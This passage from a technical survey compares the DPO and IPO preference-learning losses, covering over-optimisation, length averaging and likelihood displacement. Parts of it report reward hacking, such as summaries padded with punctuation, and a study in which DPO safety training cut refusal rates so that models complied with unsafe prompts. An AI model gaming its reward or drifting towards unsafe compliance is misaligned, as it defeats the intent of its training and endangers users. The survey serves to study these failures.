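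Multiplying the loss by a constant changes the size of each update but not the target. At the start of training, the slope of (h − 1/(2τ))² is −1/τ, so a smaller τ produces larger updates. Azar and colleagues multiply the loss by τ, which makes the initial slope −1 for every τ. In Rafailov's version, the initial slope is −2β, so a smaller β produces smaller updates. Optimisers that rescale updates cancel much of this difference.

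### One target for clear and doubtful pairs

IPO gives every labelled pair the same target, however clear the preference is. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, argues that this curbs overfitting on pairs with a clear winner but risks being too conservative on more informative pairs, where the preference is subtler. In units of reward, the target is always 1/2. If the true reward difference is 0.2, about 55% of people prefer the first answer. The target is then above the true difference, so IPO strengthens the training signal. If the true difference is 3, about 95% prefer the first answer, and the target is far below the true difference, so IPO weakens the signal. IPO can therefore be too conservative only on pairs whose true difference is above 1/2.

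IPO sets the same target for every pair only when each pair has a single label. With many labels for the same pair, its best margin is (p − ½)/τ, so a 55% preference gives 0.05/τ and a 95% preference gives 0.45/τ. Estimating how clear a preference is takes more than one label, or similar pairs elsewhere in the data. Rho trains a reward model to estimate this, which brings back a stage that DPO and IPO had removed.

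The fixed target can also leave the rejected answer more likely than the preferred one. The margin h measures change from the reference, so the policy's final log-ratio between the two answers depends on the reference's. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference favours the rejected answer by more than 1/(2τ) in log-probability, a policy with zero IPO loss still gives that answer the higher probability. For example, if the reference makes the rejected answer 1,000 times as likely as the preferred one, the log-ratio is 6.9. At τ = 0.1, meeting the target of 5 leaves the rejected answer about 7 times as likely. At τ = 0.05, the target is 10, and meeting it makes the preferred answer more likely.

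Keeping some of the reference's preference for a rejected answer can be reasonable, because one label is weak evidence against a strong prior preference and the method is meant to hold the policy near the reference. Raw probabilities are also a poor measure of preference between answers of different lengths, because every extra token lowers an answer's total probability. But if the reference strongly favours a bad answer, a large τ will preserve much of that mistake.

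### Summed and averaged log-probabilities

The derivations of DPO and IPO both use the log-probability of a whole answer, which is a sum over its tokens. Some software divides it by the number of tokens, which changes the IPO loss to

(log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] / |y_w| − log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] / |y_l| − 1/(2τ))²

where |y| is the length of an answer in tokens.

The averaging came from TRL, an open-source training library. An earlier version of its documentation, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, says that IPO averages log-probabilities "as per the paper", whereas DPO sums them. But the paper by Azar and colleagues contains no averaging. Its experiments involve only a few abstract answers with no tokens, and Grinsztajn and colleagues, including Azar, confirm that it does not discuss whether to average. A later version of the documentation no longer mentions averaging when describing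 IPO. Anyone interpreting a published IPO result therefore needs to know whether the code averaged or summed the log-probabilities.

The target depends heavily on whether the loss sums or averages the log-ratios over tokens. For two answers of 200 tokens each, τ = 0.1 sets a total margin of 5 in the summed form, but 5 per token, or 1,000 in total, in the averaged form. At that setting the averaged loss barely restrains the policy, so comparing it with summed DPO at β = 0.1 would reveal little about either objective.

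Grinsztajn and colleagues trained DPO and IPO on summarisation in both summed and averaged forms. They report in the main text that averaging raised the best coefficient tenfold, but the values in their appendix rise thirtyfold, from 0.1 to 3 for DPO and from 0.01 to 0.3 for IPO. The larger factor makes sense for summaries of a few dozen tokens. At τ = 0.3, averaged IPO has a target of 1.67 per token, or 67 in total when both summaries have 40 tokens, which is fairly close to the target of 50 for summed IPO at τ = 0.01.

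When the two answers differ in length, no choice of τ makes the forms equivalent. Grinsztajn and colleagues show that averaging corresponds to a different best policy. They obtain it by normalising the reference policy for length, finding the best policy relative to that normalised reference, and reversing the normalisation. In that policy, log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] equals the answer's length times a quantity that depends on its reward and the prompt. If two answers have the same reward, the probability of the longer one therefore moves further from the reference, up if the reward is high enough and down if it is not.

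During the first one and a half epochs, the averaged versions of both methods reached higher reward-model scores than the summed versions at a given summary length. Later their summaries grew longer, and Grinsztajn and colleagues read some outputs to find out why. They found reward hacking in all four variants, including summed IPO at its best coefficient. It was more pronounced with averaging, where some summaries ended in long runs of punctuation.

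## DPO and IPO compared on language models

IPO's fixed target guarantees a finite optimum, but only experiments can show whether it improves a real language model's answers. The most direct test is a 2024 NeurIPS study of over-optimisation by Rafailov and colleagues. They trained models on the same preference pairs with DPO, IPO and a third loss, SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), and tracked how the win rate changed as each policy moved away from the reference.

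SLiC uses a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − βh), which falls in a straight line as the margin h widens, reaches zero at h = 1/β and stays there. IPO, written as (βh − 1)², has its minimum at the same margin. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes a pair towards a wider margin at β = 0.1, relative to its push at the start of training. A negative number means the loss narrows the margin.

| Margin h | DPO | SLiC | IPO |
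|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 0.36 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0 | −2 |

SLiC and IPO both stop increasing the margin once it reaches 10. IPO also pushes less strongly as the margin approaches 10, and reduces the margin if it goes above 10. Including SLiC in the comparison therefore hints at which of these properties matters.

### Sixty-three settings on one task

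Rafailov and colleagues trained models from Pythia, a family of open models made for research, to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The models had 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned every model on summaries from that dataset, then trained it for one epoch with each loss at seven values of β, for 63 combinations of size, loss and β. They also evaluated four checkpoints spaced evenly through the epoch.

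All runs used the same optimiser, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and batches of 128 pairs. Only β was swept, so the learning rate was not tuned for each loss. The IPO loss, as written, uses the log-probability of the whole answer without averaging over tokens.

An April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's summary with the human-written one in the dataset, and the researchers randomly swapped the order of the two to offset any position bias. Each evaluation used 256 held-out posts, so a measured win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 6 points either way. The gap between two checkpoints has to be nearly 9 points to be clearly more than noise, or somewhat less if the judge's verdicts for the two tend to agree on the same posts. A pattern that recurs across many runs is therefore much better evidence than any single pair of points.

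### Rise and fall under every loss

All three losses produced the hump. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate first rose and then fell. This happened when the researchers compared the final models across values of β, and also when they followed single runs through the epoch. Runs that a small β held only loosely often had their best win rate after 25% of the data, then got worse while the KL divergence kept rising. (One appendix caption ties the early decline to a "low KL budget", which contradicts the main text unless it refers to a low β.)

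DPO and SLiC performed similarly. IPO seemed less prone to over-optimisation and generally ended at a lower KL divergence for the same β. Rafailov and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier work on learning from preferences and from demonstrations, where a fixed margin also made training more stable.

β clearly affected the final KL divergence for every loss, as expected when training stops well short of the optimum.

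A finite stopping point doesn't seem to be enough to explain IPO's result, although it is the simplest explanation. SLiC's loss stops widening the gap at the same margin as IPO's, yet SLiC's results were similar to DPO's. If the decline came only from a loss that never stops widening the gap, SLiC should have avoided it as well as IPO did.

Model size made a large difference. At the same settings, the 1B model moved much further from the reference model than the larger models did, had lower win rates and showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately. IPO did not prevent this. The 6.9B model was generally less prone to decline, and with IPO its KL divergence was much better controlled and it showed little or no over-optimisation.

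Policy size seems to matter more under DPO than in the older pipeline, where Gao and colleagues found that it mattered little. This is probably because a DPO policy also defines the implicit reward, so making it larger resembles making the policy and the reward model larger together. Larger reward models did help in Gao's experiments.

The 6.9B result is weak evidence that over-optimisation disappears in larger models. The trend covers only three model sizes, and Barla and colleagues saw DPO's win rate drop sharply in models of seven and eight billion parameters after several epochs. The IPO result is also uncertain, because with 256 posts per evaluation, a real drop of several points could appear as "little or no" decline.

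To check whether the hump was specific to Pythia or to summaries, Rafailov and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on Anthropic-HH, a set of human preferences between answers in dialogues. They report the same trend, but only for DPO and SLiC, so the result supports the general finding without providing evidence about IPO.

The win rate again rose and then fell when they plotted it against a different measure of distance, the square root of the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). This divergence weights each answer by its probability under the reference instead of the trained policy, so it responds more to answers that the policy has become much less likely to give. They estimated it from the average fall in the log-probability of preferred answers on held-out data. The estimate is approximate and assumes that the reference has learned to write answers like the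 preferred ones.

None of these plots identifies the answers that gained probability, so they establish over-optimisation but not reward hacking.

### How much the fitted curve reveals

Gao's curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in d = √KL fitted them about as well.

To see what this implies, suppose that all three curves peak at the same KL divergence and with the same gain. The table gives the gain since the start of training as a share of the gain at the peak:

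| KL, relative to its value at the peak | Gao's curve | Quadratic in d | Quadratic in KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85% | 75% | 44% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2.25 | 89% | 75% | −56% |
| 4 | 61% | 0% | −800% |

On the two curves that fit well, a policy that has moved a quarter as far in KL as the best policy already has about three-quarters or more of the gain. Stopping somewhat short of the peak therefore gives up little of the gain, which is useful because nobody knows in advance where the peak is.

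The same two curves diverge past the peak. At four times the peak's KL divergence, one predicts that over half the gain remains, while the other predicts that none does. Both fit about equally well, so the data don't show how fast quality falls, and neither curve is reliable for KL values beyond those in the experiment.

The constants are also harder to interpret than in the original setting, where they depended on the reward model's size and data. Unlike a gold score, a win rate cannot go above 100%.

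### Staying closer, or doing better at the same distance

IPO's smaller decline could mean that its answers are better at a given KL divergence, or only that it moves the policy less at a given β. A DPO user can also move the policy less by raising β or stopping training sooner.

The experiments by Rafailov and colleagues support the claim about movement, though part of the effect comes from DPO's and IPO's coefficients being on different scales. Their support for the claim about quality is much weaker. When they discuss their plots, they compare the losses at equal β but never at equal KL divergence.

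IPO could show less decline than DPO even if both had the same relation between KL and quality. With the made-up constants used earlier, α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain on Gao's curve peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4. Suppose that, at the same regularisation strength, a DPO run ends at a KL divergence of 20 and an IPO run ends at 8. DPO's gain would have dropped to 1.12, while IPO's would still be 1.36. The plot for IPO would show almost no decline because the run ended close to the peak.

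At 6.9B, IPO's better control of the KL divergence and the lack of decline in its win rate may therefore be the same finding. An IPO run that kept a high win rate at KL values where DPO was already failing would be evidence of a real advantage. Testing this requires many checkpoints trained with each loss, spread over a wide range of KL divergence.

### Six losses against one gold judge

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO and IPO on language models. Six of IPO's seven inventors co-wrote the paper, so any bias would presumably favour IPO.

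They treat DPO, IPO and SLiC as members of one family, whose losses all have the form

average of f(βh) over the pairs

Any f that slopes downwards at zero initially widens the margin. A person's choice between two answers is a binary outcome, so the standard losses for binary classification are all candidates for f. The logistic loss gives DPO, the hinge loss gives SLiC (without the original method's supervised term) and the squared loss gives IPO. Three other standard losses had no counterpart among preference methods, so Tang and colleagues tested those too.

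For small margins, they approximate f by a quadratic:

f(βh) ≈ f(0) + f′(0) · βh + ½ f″(0) · β²h²

The linear term favours a wider margin and the squared term penalises movement from the reference. IPO's loss is already quadratic, so near the start of training every smooth loss in the family behaves like IPO with its coefficient multiplied by |f″(0)/f′(0)|. For DPO this ratio is ½. Working it out for the other losses, and writing z for βh, gives:

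| Loss | f(z) | Effect on the gap beyond z = 1 | Matching IPO coefficient for small gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−z)) | keeps widening it, more and more weakly | β/2 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | keeps widening it, more and more weakly | β |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^z)² | keeps widening it, more and more weakly | β/2 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − z) | none | none, as f″(0) = 0 |
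| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | none | β |
| Squared (IPO) | (z − 1)² | narrows it | β |

Tang and colleagues first trained a policy with each of the six losses on Azar's dataset of three answers, in which answer a always wins. The losses that stop widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers kept the policy from putting all its probability on a. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses kept pushing the policy towards a. Tang and colleagues add that people's preferences are almost never this consistent in practice, and that these three losses also behave reasonably well when preferences are less consistent.

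The main experiment again used summarisation, with human preference data from Reddit posts. An 11-billion-parameter preference model served as the gold judge, comparing each policy's summaries with those of a fixed baseline policy. For each loss, the researchers swept β and trained for 20,000 steps at two learning rates, evaluating a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. They pooled the checkpoints from all values of β and plotted the gold win rate against the KL divergence.

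With every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The curves looked alike, peaking at similar win rates and similar KL divergences. The exponential loss may have been slightly better than the rest, but Tang and colleagues doubt that the difference is statistically significant. They conclude that with any of these losses, some combination of β and training time can reach a given level of performance.

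This experiment is the best evidence here on whether IPO is better than DPO at equal KL, and it suggests that IPO is not, or at least not by much. The experiment could have revealed a large advantage for IPO but did not. The researchers compared the curves by eye, so they could have missed a small one. The gold judge also has the same limitation as Gao's gold model.

Changing the loss from DPO to IPO therefore seems to act much as the KL penalty did in Gao's experiments, stopping the policy earlier on the same curve. Changing β within DPO seems to do the same, since the checkpoints for neighbouring values of β formed one continuous curve. Extreme values of β still worked badly. At β = 0.01, DPO soon reached a large KL divergence and a poor win rate. At β = 100, it stayed so close to the starting model that it struggled to reach the peak.

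The two studies are compatible. Rafailov and colleagues trained for one epoch at a low learning rate, so their 6.9B IPO runs may have stayed on the rising or flat part of the curve. Tang and colleagues used learning rates 20 and 60 times higher, though rates aren't exactly comparable across models and optimisers, and moved the policy far enough for IPO to decline as well.

### The coefficient mattered more than the loss

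The best β did differ between losses. The squared and truncated quadratic losses reached their best win rates at a β of about 1, and the others mostly at about 10. The evidence for DPO is less consistent, because elsewhere in the paper Tang and colleagues put its best overall value near 1. The direction of the difference matches Grinsztajn and colleagues' result with Llama 2, where DPO's best coefficient was larger than IPO's.

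The small-margin approximation predicts only some of this. It implies that DPO regularises half as strongly as IPO at the same β, which is the right direction. But it also implies that the exponential loss regularises as strongly as IPO, and that loss did best at a β of about 10, like DPO. The losses' behaviour at wider margins evidently matters too.

The truncated quadratic loss helps to explain why IPO and SLiC behave differently. It is identical to IPO up to the target margin and flat beyond it, so it never narrows a margin that has grown too wide. Yet its best β and its KL divergence were close to IPO's. At large β, SLiC's KL divergence fell between those of these two losses and those of the losses that never stop widening the margin. IPO's lower KL divergence therefore seems to come more from pushing less as the margin approaches the target than from narrowing margins that exceed it.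 This reading is tentative because it rests on summary curves from one task.

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different judge, the language model PaLM 2, which judged 2,000 summaries against those of a fixed opponent. That sample gives a standard error of about 1 percentage point, a third of that in the Pythia study. The losses again performed about equally well at their best settings. The best β was now between 0.1 and 1 for all of them, and large values hurt performance more. Tang and colleagues conclude that the choice of β appears to matter more than the choice of loss.

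Comparing DPO and IPO at the same β can therefore favour either one. In the gold-judge experiment, β = 1 was the best setting for IPO but may have been too low for DPO, while β = 10 may have favoured DPO. A fair test has to sweep β separately for each loss, over a range wide enough that performance drops at both ends.

### Why one score cannot show over-optimisation

Papers that introduce a new preference loss often compare it with DPO and IPO using one benchmark score per method. Such a score can help a developer choose a model, but it does not measure over-optimisation, because it does not show where on the hump the model lies.

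On Gao's curve with the same made-up constants, policies at KL divergences of 1.85 and 18.9 both have a gain of 1.15, so a benchmark would rank them equal. More training would improve the first, but the second is already past the peak. If IPO scored higher than both, it might only mean that its default coefficient happened to leave it nearer the peak.

Even a curve of win rates over training is incomplete without the KL divergence. Training with two different losses can produce the same sequence of policies at different speeds, and win rates will appear to decline sooner under the faster one. Plotting quality against KL removes this effect. Gao's warning about comparing different algorithms by KL applies less here, because DPO and IPO train on the same pairs with losses that depend only on the margin, though the comparison is still not exact.

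### Where IPO's hold on the policy weakens

Some later work makes a stronger claim for IPO than these experiments support. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which uses IPO in one version of its training method, states that IPO "resolves issues of over-optimization in DPO". It gives the usual argument that IPO's reward is bounded, unlike DPO's.

This is correct about the objective from which IPO is derived. But IPO's best policy is still extreme when the coefficient is small, and the IPO loss doesn't compute the KL penalty anyway. Expanding Rafailov's version of the loss for a single pair gives

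(βh − 1)² = 1 − 2βh + β²h²

Only the β²h² term restrains the policy, and it depends on the margin between two answers in the dataset. Tang and colleagues show that if the answers came from the policy instead, a step that reduced the average of h² would be the same, up to a constant factor, as a step that reduced the KL divergence. With answers from a fixed dataset, reducing the average of h² may not reduce the KL divergence.

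They give a simple example in which the reference and the data are each a mixture of three bell curves, and training can only shift the policy sideways. The squared penalty and the KL divergence are both zero when the policy matches the reference. But the penalty also has local minima far from the reference, where training that reduces it can get stuck.

In the summarisation runs, Tang and colleagues measured the KL divergence and the penalty, the average of ½h², while training with IPO. At large β the two rose together. Over the range where they were well correlated, the penalty went from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 32. Both grew about a hundredfold, so the penalty tracked the KL divergence fairly well at roughly a tenth of its size. Tang and colleagues describe the change in KL as an order of magnitude more drastic, which is true in absolute terms but not in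 relative terms.

At small β, the penalty grew quickly and was no longer a good indicator of how far the policy had moved. The other losses followed a similar pattern, and DPO's KL divergence varied slightly more than most.

IPO offers limited protection against a badly chosen β. When β was large, IPO's median KL divergence during training was lower than DPO's, but the policy was already fairly close to the reference. When β was small and over-optimisation was the main danger, Tang and colleagues found little difference between any of the losses. Rafailov and colleagues found that IPO generally had lower KL divergences, so the value of β at which its advantage fades probably depends on the model and the length of training.

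## Probability that moves to answers nobody compared

IPO constrains the policy only weakly at small coefficients, and changing the target can't fully fix this because IPO, like DPO, depends only on the margin between two answers. Halving the probability of both answers leaves the margin unchanged, and the lost probability goes to other answers. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) make this criticism of both methods in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*. They argue that IPO controls the ratio between the two answers but doesn't keep either answer's probability near its value under the reference.

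### Two answers compared and a third left out

Rafailov and colleagues give a small example. A prompt has three possible answers. People compared a with b twice, and each won once. Nobody compared c with anything. If h is the margin of a over b, the two losses, summed over both comparisons, are

DPO: −log σ(βh) − log σ(−βh)

IPO: (h − 1/(2τ))² + (−h − 1/(2τ))² = 2h² + 1/(2τ²)

Both are smallest at h = 0. With a uniform reference, that means only that a and b must have equal probabilities, so all of these policies minimise both losses:

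| a | b | c | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 1.04 |

Raising β or τ doesn't help, because the minimum stays at h = 0. The policy in the last row almost always gives an answer that nobody has judged, and it has the same loss as a policy that hasn't moved.

Azar and colleagues report an experiment that seems to contradict this. Their printed dataset also has two answers with one win each, yet they found that DPO ignored the reference while IPO's probability for the third answer, c, depended on τ. Those two comparisons alone can't produce this difference, since c appears in neither method's loss. They describe only the pair of a and c as unobserved, so the data they actually used probably included a comparison between b and c, which c lost. DPO would then push c's probability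 towards zero, as it does with any answer that never wins.

### Far more answers than comparisons

The same freedom exists in any preference dataset. Let u be the vector of values log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], with one entry for every possible answer to every prompt. Let Q be a matrix with one row per comparison, where each row has +1 in the preferred answer's position, −1 in the rejected answer's and 0 everywhere else. Then Qu contains the margin of every pair, and both losses depend on the policy only through Qu.

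Adding any vector in the null space of Q to u leaves Qu, and therefore the loss, unchanged. In the example, the rows of Q are (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), so the null space contains (1, 1, 0), which shifts a and b together, and (0, 0, 1), which shifts c alone. Probabilities must add up to one, so raising c forces a and b down. The table shows this trade-off, the only freedom that remains.

The null space is enormous for real models. The Reddit data that Rafailov and colleagues used contain 92,000 comparisons, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁸⁸ different 40-token summaries of a single post.

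They adapt an earlier result to show that the losses then have infinitely many minima that put weight on answers outside the data. It has two conditions:

1. The null space contains a change, other than zero, that affects only answers in the data.
2. Every prompt has at least one possible answer that isn't in the data.

The proof lowers the probabilities of some compared answers without changing any margin, then raises the probability of an unseen answer until the total is one again. Rafailov and colleagues consider the second condition trivial and the first harder to meet, and they give conflicting labels as one way to meet it.

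The first condition is always met when each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt. Every row contains one +1 and one −1, so lowering the log-probabilities of all the compared answers by the same amount changes no margin. Conflicting labels matter to DPO because without them its loss may have no finite minimum. IPO's loss has one with or without them, so the result applies to IPO even with a single comparison. Suppose a beat b once, the reference is uniform and τ = 0.1. IPO's target margin is then 5, which makes a about 148 times as likely as b. A policy that gives a 0.993 and b 0.007 meets this target almost exactly and leaves next to nothing for c. A policy that gives c 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 between a and b in the same ratio also meets it.

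### What IPO's uniqueness proof requires

The uniqueness proof described earlier doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the comparison distribution μ and the reference cover the same answers. In an appendix, Azar and colleagues give an example where the reference is uniform over three answers but μ produces only two of them. Every policy with the right probability ratio between those two is then a global minimum of the IPO loss, whatever probability it gives the third.

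Sampling the pairs from the reference policy formally meets the condition, because μ and the reference are then the same. But the proof uses the average over every pair that μ could produce, and a dataset contains only a few of them, so the loss that developers minimise on that dataset still has a null space.

Reward models are also trained only on the answers people compared, so their scores for other answers are guesses. But in the older pipeline, the KL penalty applies to whatever the policy writes, and exactly one policy is best for any given set of scores. DPO and IPO train the policy directly on the comparisons, and their losses don't determine how it spreads probability over the other answers.

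### Where training goes in practice

The null-space argument shows which solutions the losses permit, but training starts at the reference and may never reach the bad ones. It wouldn't reach them if every answer had its own adjustable score. Suppose again that a beat b once. IPO's gradient would raise a's score, lower b's by the same amount and leave c's unchanged. From a uniform start at τ = 0.1, training would end with probabilities of 0.918 for a, 0.006 for b and 0.075 for c, so c's probability would have fallen from 1/3.

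A language model uses the same weights to produce a, b, c and every other answer, so updating them for one pair can raise or lower the probability of c.

Rafailov and colleagues tested this on a small recurrent network, which, like a language model, produces a sequence one step at a time. Each sequence had three steps with three choices at each, giving 27 possible sequences, few enough to track the probability of every one. They first trained the network on three example sequences. They then trained it on a single preference between two of those sequences, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at coefficients of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

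Under all three losses, a large share of the probability moved to a few sequences outside the preference pair. With IPO and SLiC, the probability of the compared sequences could fall substantially. The trends were similar at all three coefficients. DPO sometimes kept much of its probability on the preferred sequence, but its results varied a lot between repeated runs, and the IPO and SLiC results were noisy too. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this variation to the many solutions that each loss allows, which is plausible, although small networks also vary between runs for other reasons. IPO's finite target did not prevent probability from moving outside the pair here, but one preference and 27 sequences are too few to estimate how often this happens in a language model.

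### When the preferred answer loses probability

In language models, the preferred answer often becomes less likely during training even though the margin grows. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement and define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while the loss improves. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if those answers are much worse.

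Earlier researchers had blamed the model's limited capacity, interference between training examples or the initial fine-tuning. Pal and colleagues suggested in *Smaug* (2024) that the problem comes from pairs whose texts differ by only a few edits. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications by training on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned the models on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO for 100 steps. The table shows the preferred token's probability before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

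| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, and forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no", and "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
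| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure", and "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability went mostly to harmless variants, such as the same word in lower case. When they had similar meanings, it often went to words that meant the opposite. Razin and colleagues report similar results for IPO and for models without the initial fine-tuning.

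### How preferring "No" to "Never" can produce "Yes"

In their explanation, a model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, the vector v, and scores each possible next token by the dot product W · v, where W is that token's own vector. Training on a preference for "No" over "Never" moves v in the direction W_No − W_Never. Whatever the two words have in common, including their negative meaning, largely cancels in that difference, and what remains may point towards "Yes".

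Made-up vectors with two coordinates show how this works. Let the first coordinate stand for negation, and let the vectors be (3, 1) for "No", (3, −1) for "Never" and (−3, 2) for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, 2). Moving v by that amount raises the score of "No" by 2, lowers that of "Never" by 2 and raises that of "Yes" by 4. If the model starts with probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10 and only v changes, training gives:

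| Stage | Margin | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| IPO's target at τ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| IPO's target at τ = 0.1 | 5 | 0.41 | 0.0002 | 0.59 |
| DPO at β = 0.1, still widening | 10 | 0.05 | 0.0000001 | 0.95 |

On a single pair, every loss that depends only on the margin pushes v in the same direction. IPO changes how far v moves. A large τ stops v before it does much damage, but at τ = 0.1, "Yes" is already more probable than "No" when training reaches the target, where the IPO loss is zero.

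Razin and colleagues' full analysis also lets the token vectors change during training. In their measurements, the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' vectors pointed mostly away from the preferred token's vector. This fits the explanation, because moving along such a difference does little to raise the preferred token's probability.

For longer answers, the model's internal vectors at each position matter too. Let S_w be the sum of these vectors over the preferred answer and S_l the sum over the rejected one. Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score, which they call CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity):

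CHES = S_w · S_l − S_w · S_w

A higher CHES score should mean more displacement, that is, a larger fall in the probability of the preferred answer. To test this, researchers ranked the pairs in two common preference datasets by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking and trained a model on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, the order of the groups by CHES exactly matched their order by size of fall for every model tested. Training on groups with low scores raised the probability of their preferred answers. Edit distance, the measure associated with *Smaug*, did not predict the fall. Results with the other dataset and with IPO were similar.

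### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

The most serious result concerns safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. For each unsafe prompt, each model wrote two answers, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. The researchers ranked refusals higher, used a reward model to break ties, and trained each model on its own pairs with DPO.

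| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the drop on held-out prompts was similar. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers had been refusals. On those prompts, training taught the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never", and probability moved from refusals to answers that complied. After training, the model complied with some prompts it had originally refused twice.

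This is one of the clearest cases of reward hacking under DPO in the sense used here. The training loss improved, but the researchers found that some answers the labelling rule would have rejected had become more probable. There was no competing training goal, since every comparison of a refusal with a non-refusal favoured the refusal.

Training only on pairs of two non-refusals also lowered refusal rates, as did training only on pairs of two refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. So did training on a separate set of human-labelled answers from many models. Adding a loss term that directly raises the preferred answer's likelihood also prevented it, though filtering increased refusals more. Because the same loss worked well on some pairs and badly on others, much of the problem comes from which answers the pairs contrast.

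### Does suppressing the rejected answer cause the fall?

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) explain this differently in *3D-Properties*. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the rejected answer's probability is π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x) times as large as the gradient with respect to the preferred answer's probability. This ratio grows without limit as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero. They argue that training then does little except suppress rejected answers. Preferred answers also become less likely, because they share words and patterns with the rejected ones, and probability spreads to unseen answers.

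They illustrate this with a small network that chooses among ten answers, two of which appear in no comparison. The preferred answers gained probability at first but lost it much later in training, when the two unseen answers gained probability.

The gradient argument is weaker than it looks because it depends on taking gradients with respect to probabilities. With respect to log-probabilities, which the network's scores control more directly, the gradients for the two answers are always equal in size and opposite in sign. Yan and colleagues also find, in an appendix, that the gradients on individual tokens are of similar size for both answers. The ratio between the two answers' gradients is the same for IPO and every other loss that depends only on the margin, so it can't explain differences between these losses. The account based on shared vectors explains more, since it predicts which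 pairs cause displacement.

### Why some fall is expected

The probability of the preferred answers can fall even as the policy improves. A preferred answer is only the better of two, and a good policy may shift towards answers better than either. Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers usually fine-tune the reference on the preferred answers before DPO begins. The average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the preferred answers is then roughly −KL(π_ref ‖ π), the forward KL divergence from their summarisation plots with its sign reversed. This is zero before training and negative once the policy differs from the reference. In the earlier example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the best policy raises the average reward from 0.70 to 1.35, while the average log-probability of the reference's answers falls by about 0.33.

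Rafailov and colleagues conclude that some drop in likelihood may be necessary for improvement, because the win rate in those summarisation plots rose before it fell. This is slightly too strong as a general claim, since it depends on the reference model resembling the preferred answers.

The maths experiments by Yan and colleagues show that the direction of the change reveals little. They trained Baichuan2-33B on four sets of pairs. The preferred answers came from either the model itself or a dataset's official solutions, and the rejected answers came from either the model itself or a weaker model. GPT-4 then graded the trained model's answers to two sets of maths problems.

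| Source of preferred answers | Source of rejected answers | Change in log-probability per token, preferred | Change, rejected | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model itself | Model itself | −0.003 | −0.004 | 47.5% |
| Official solutions | Model itself | +0.158 | −0.073 | 44.2% |
| Model itself | Weaker model | +0.002 | −0.313 | 44.5% |
| Official solutions | Weaker model | +0.057 | −0.078 | 46.6% |

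Before training, the model got full marks on 44.5% of the problems. The preferred answers became less likely only in the setting with the best result. A smaller 13-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with a larger fall of 0.05 per token. Yan and colleagues emphasise how quickly the rejected answers become less likely, and their likelihood fell least in the best setting. But across the other three settings, the size of that fall doesn't match the order of the scores.

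The harm depends on which answers gain probability, and this can't be determined from the preferred answer's likelihood. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has worked well and many answers to a prompt are acceptable. When models were trained to refuse, the alternatives included answers that the training was meant to prevent. Razin and colleagues could easily sort those answers into refusals and non-refusals, but they say that for most tasks it is hard to describe which answers will gain probability.

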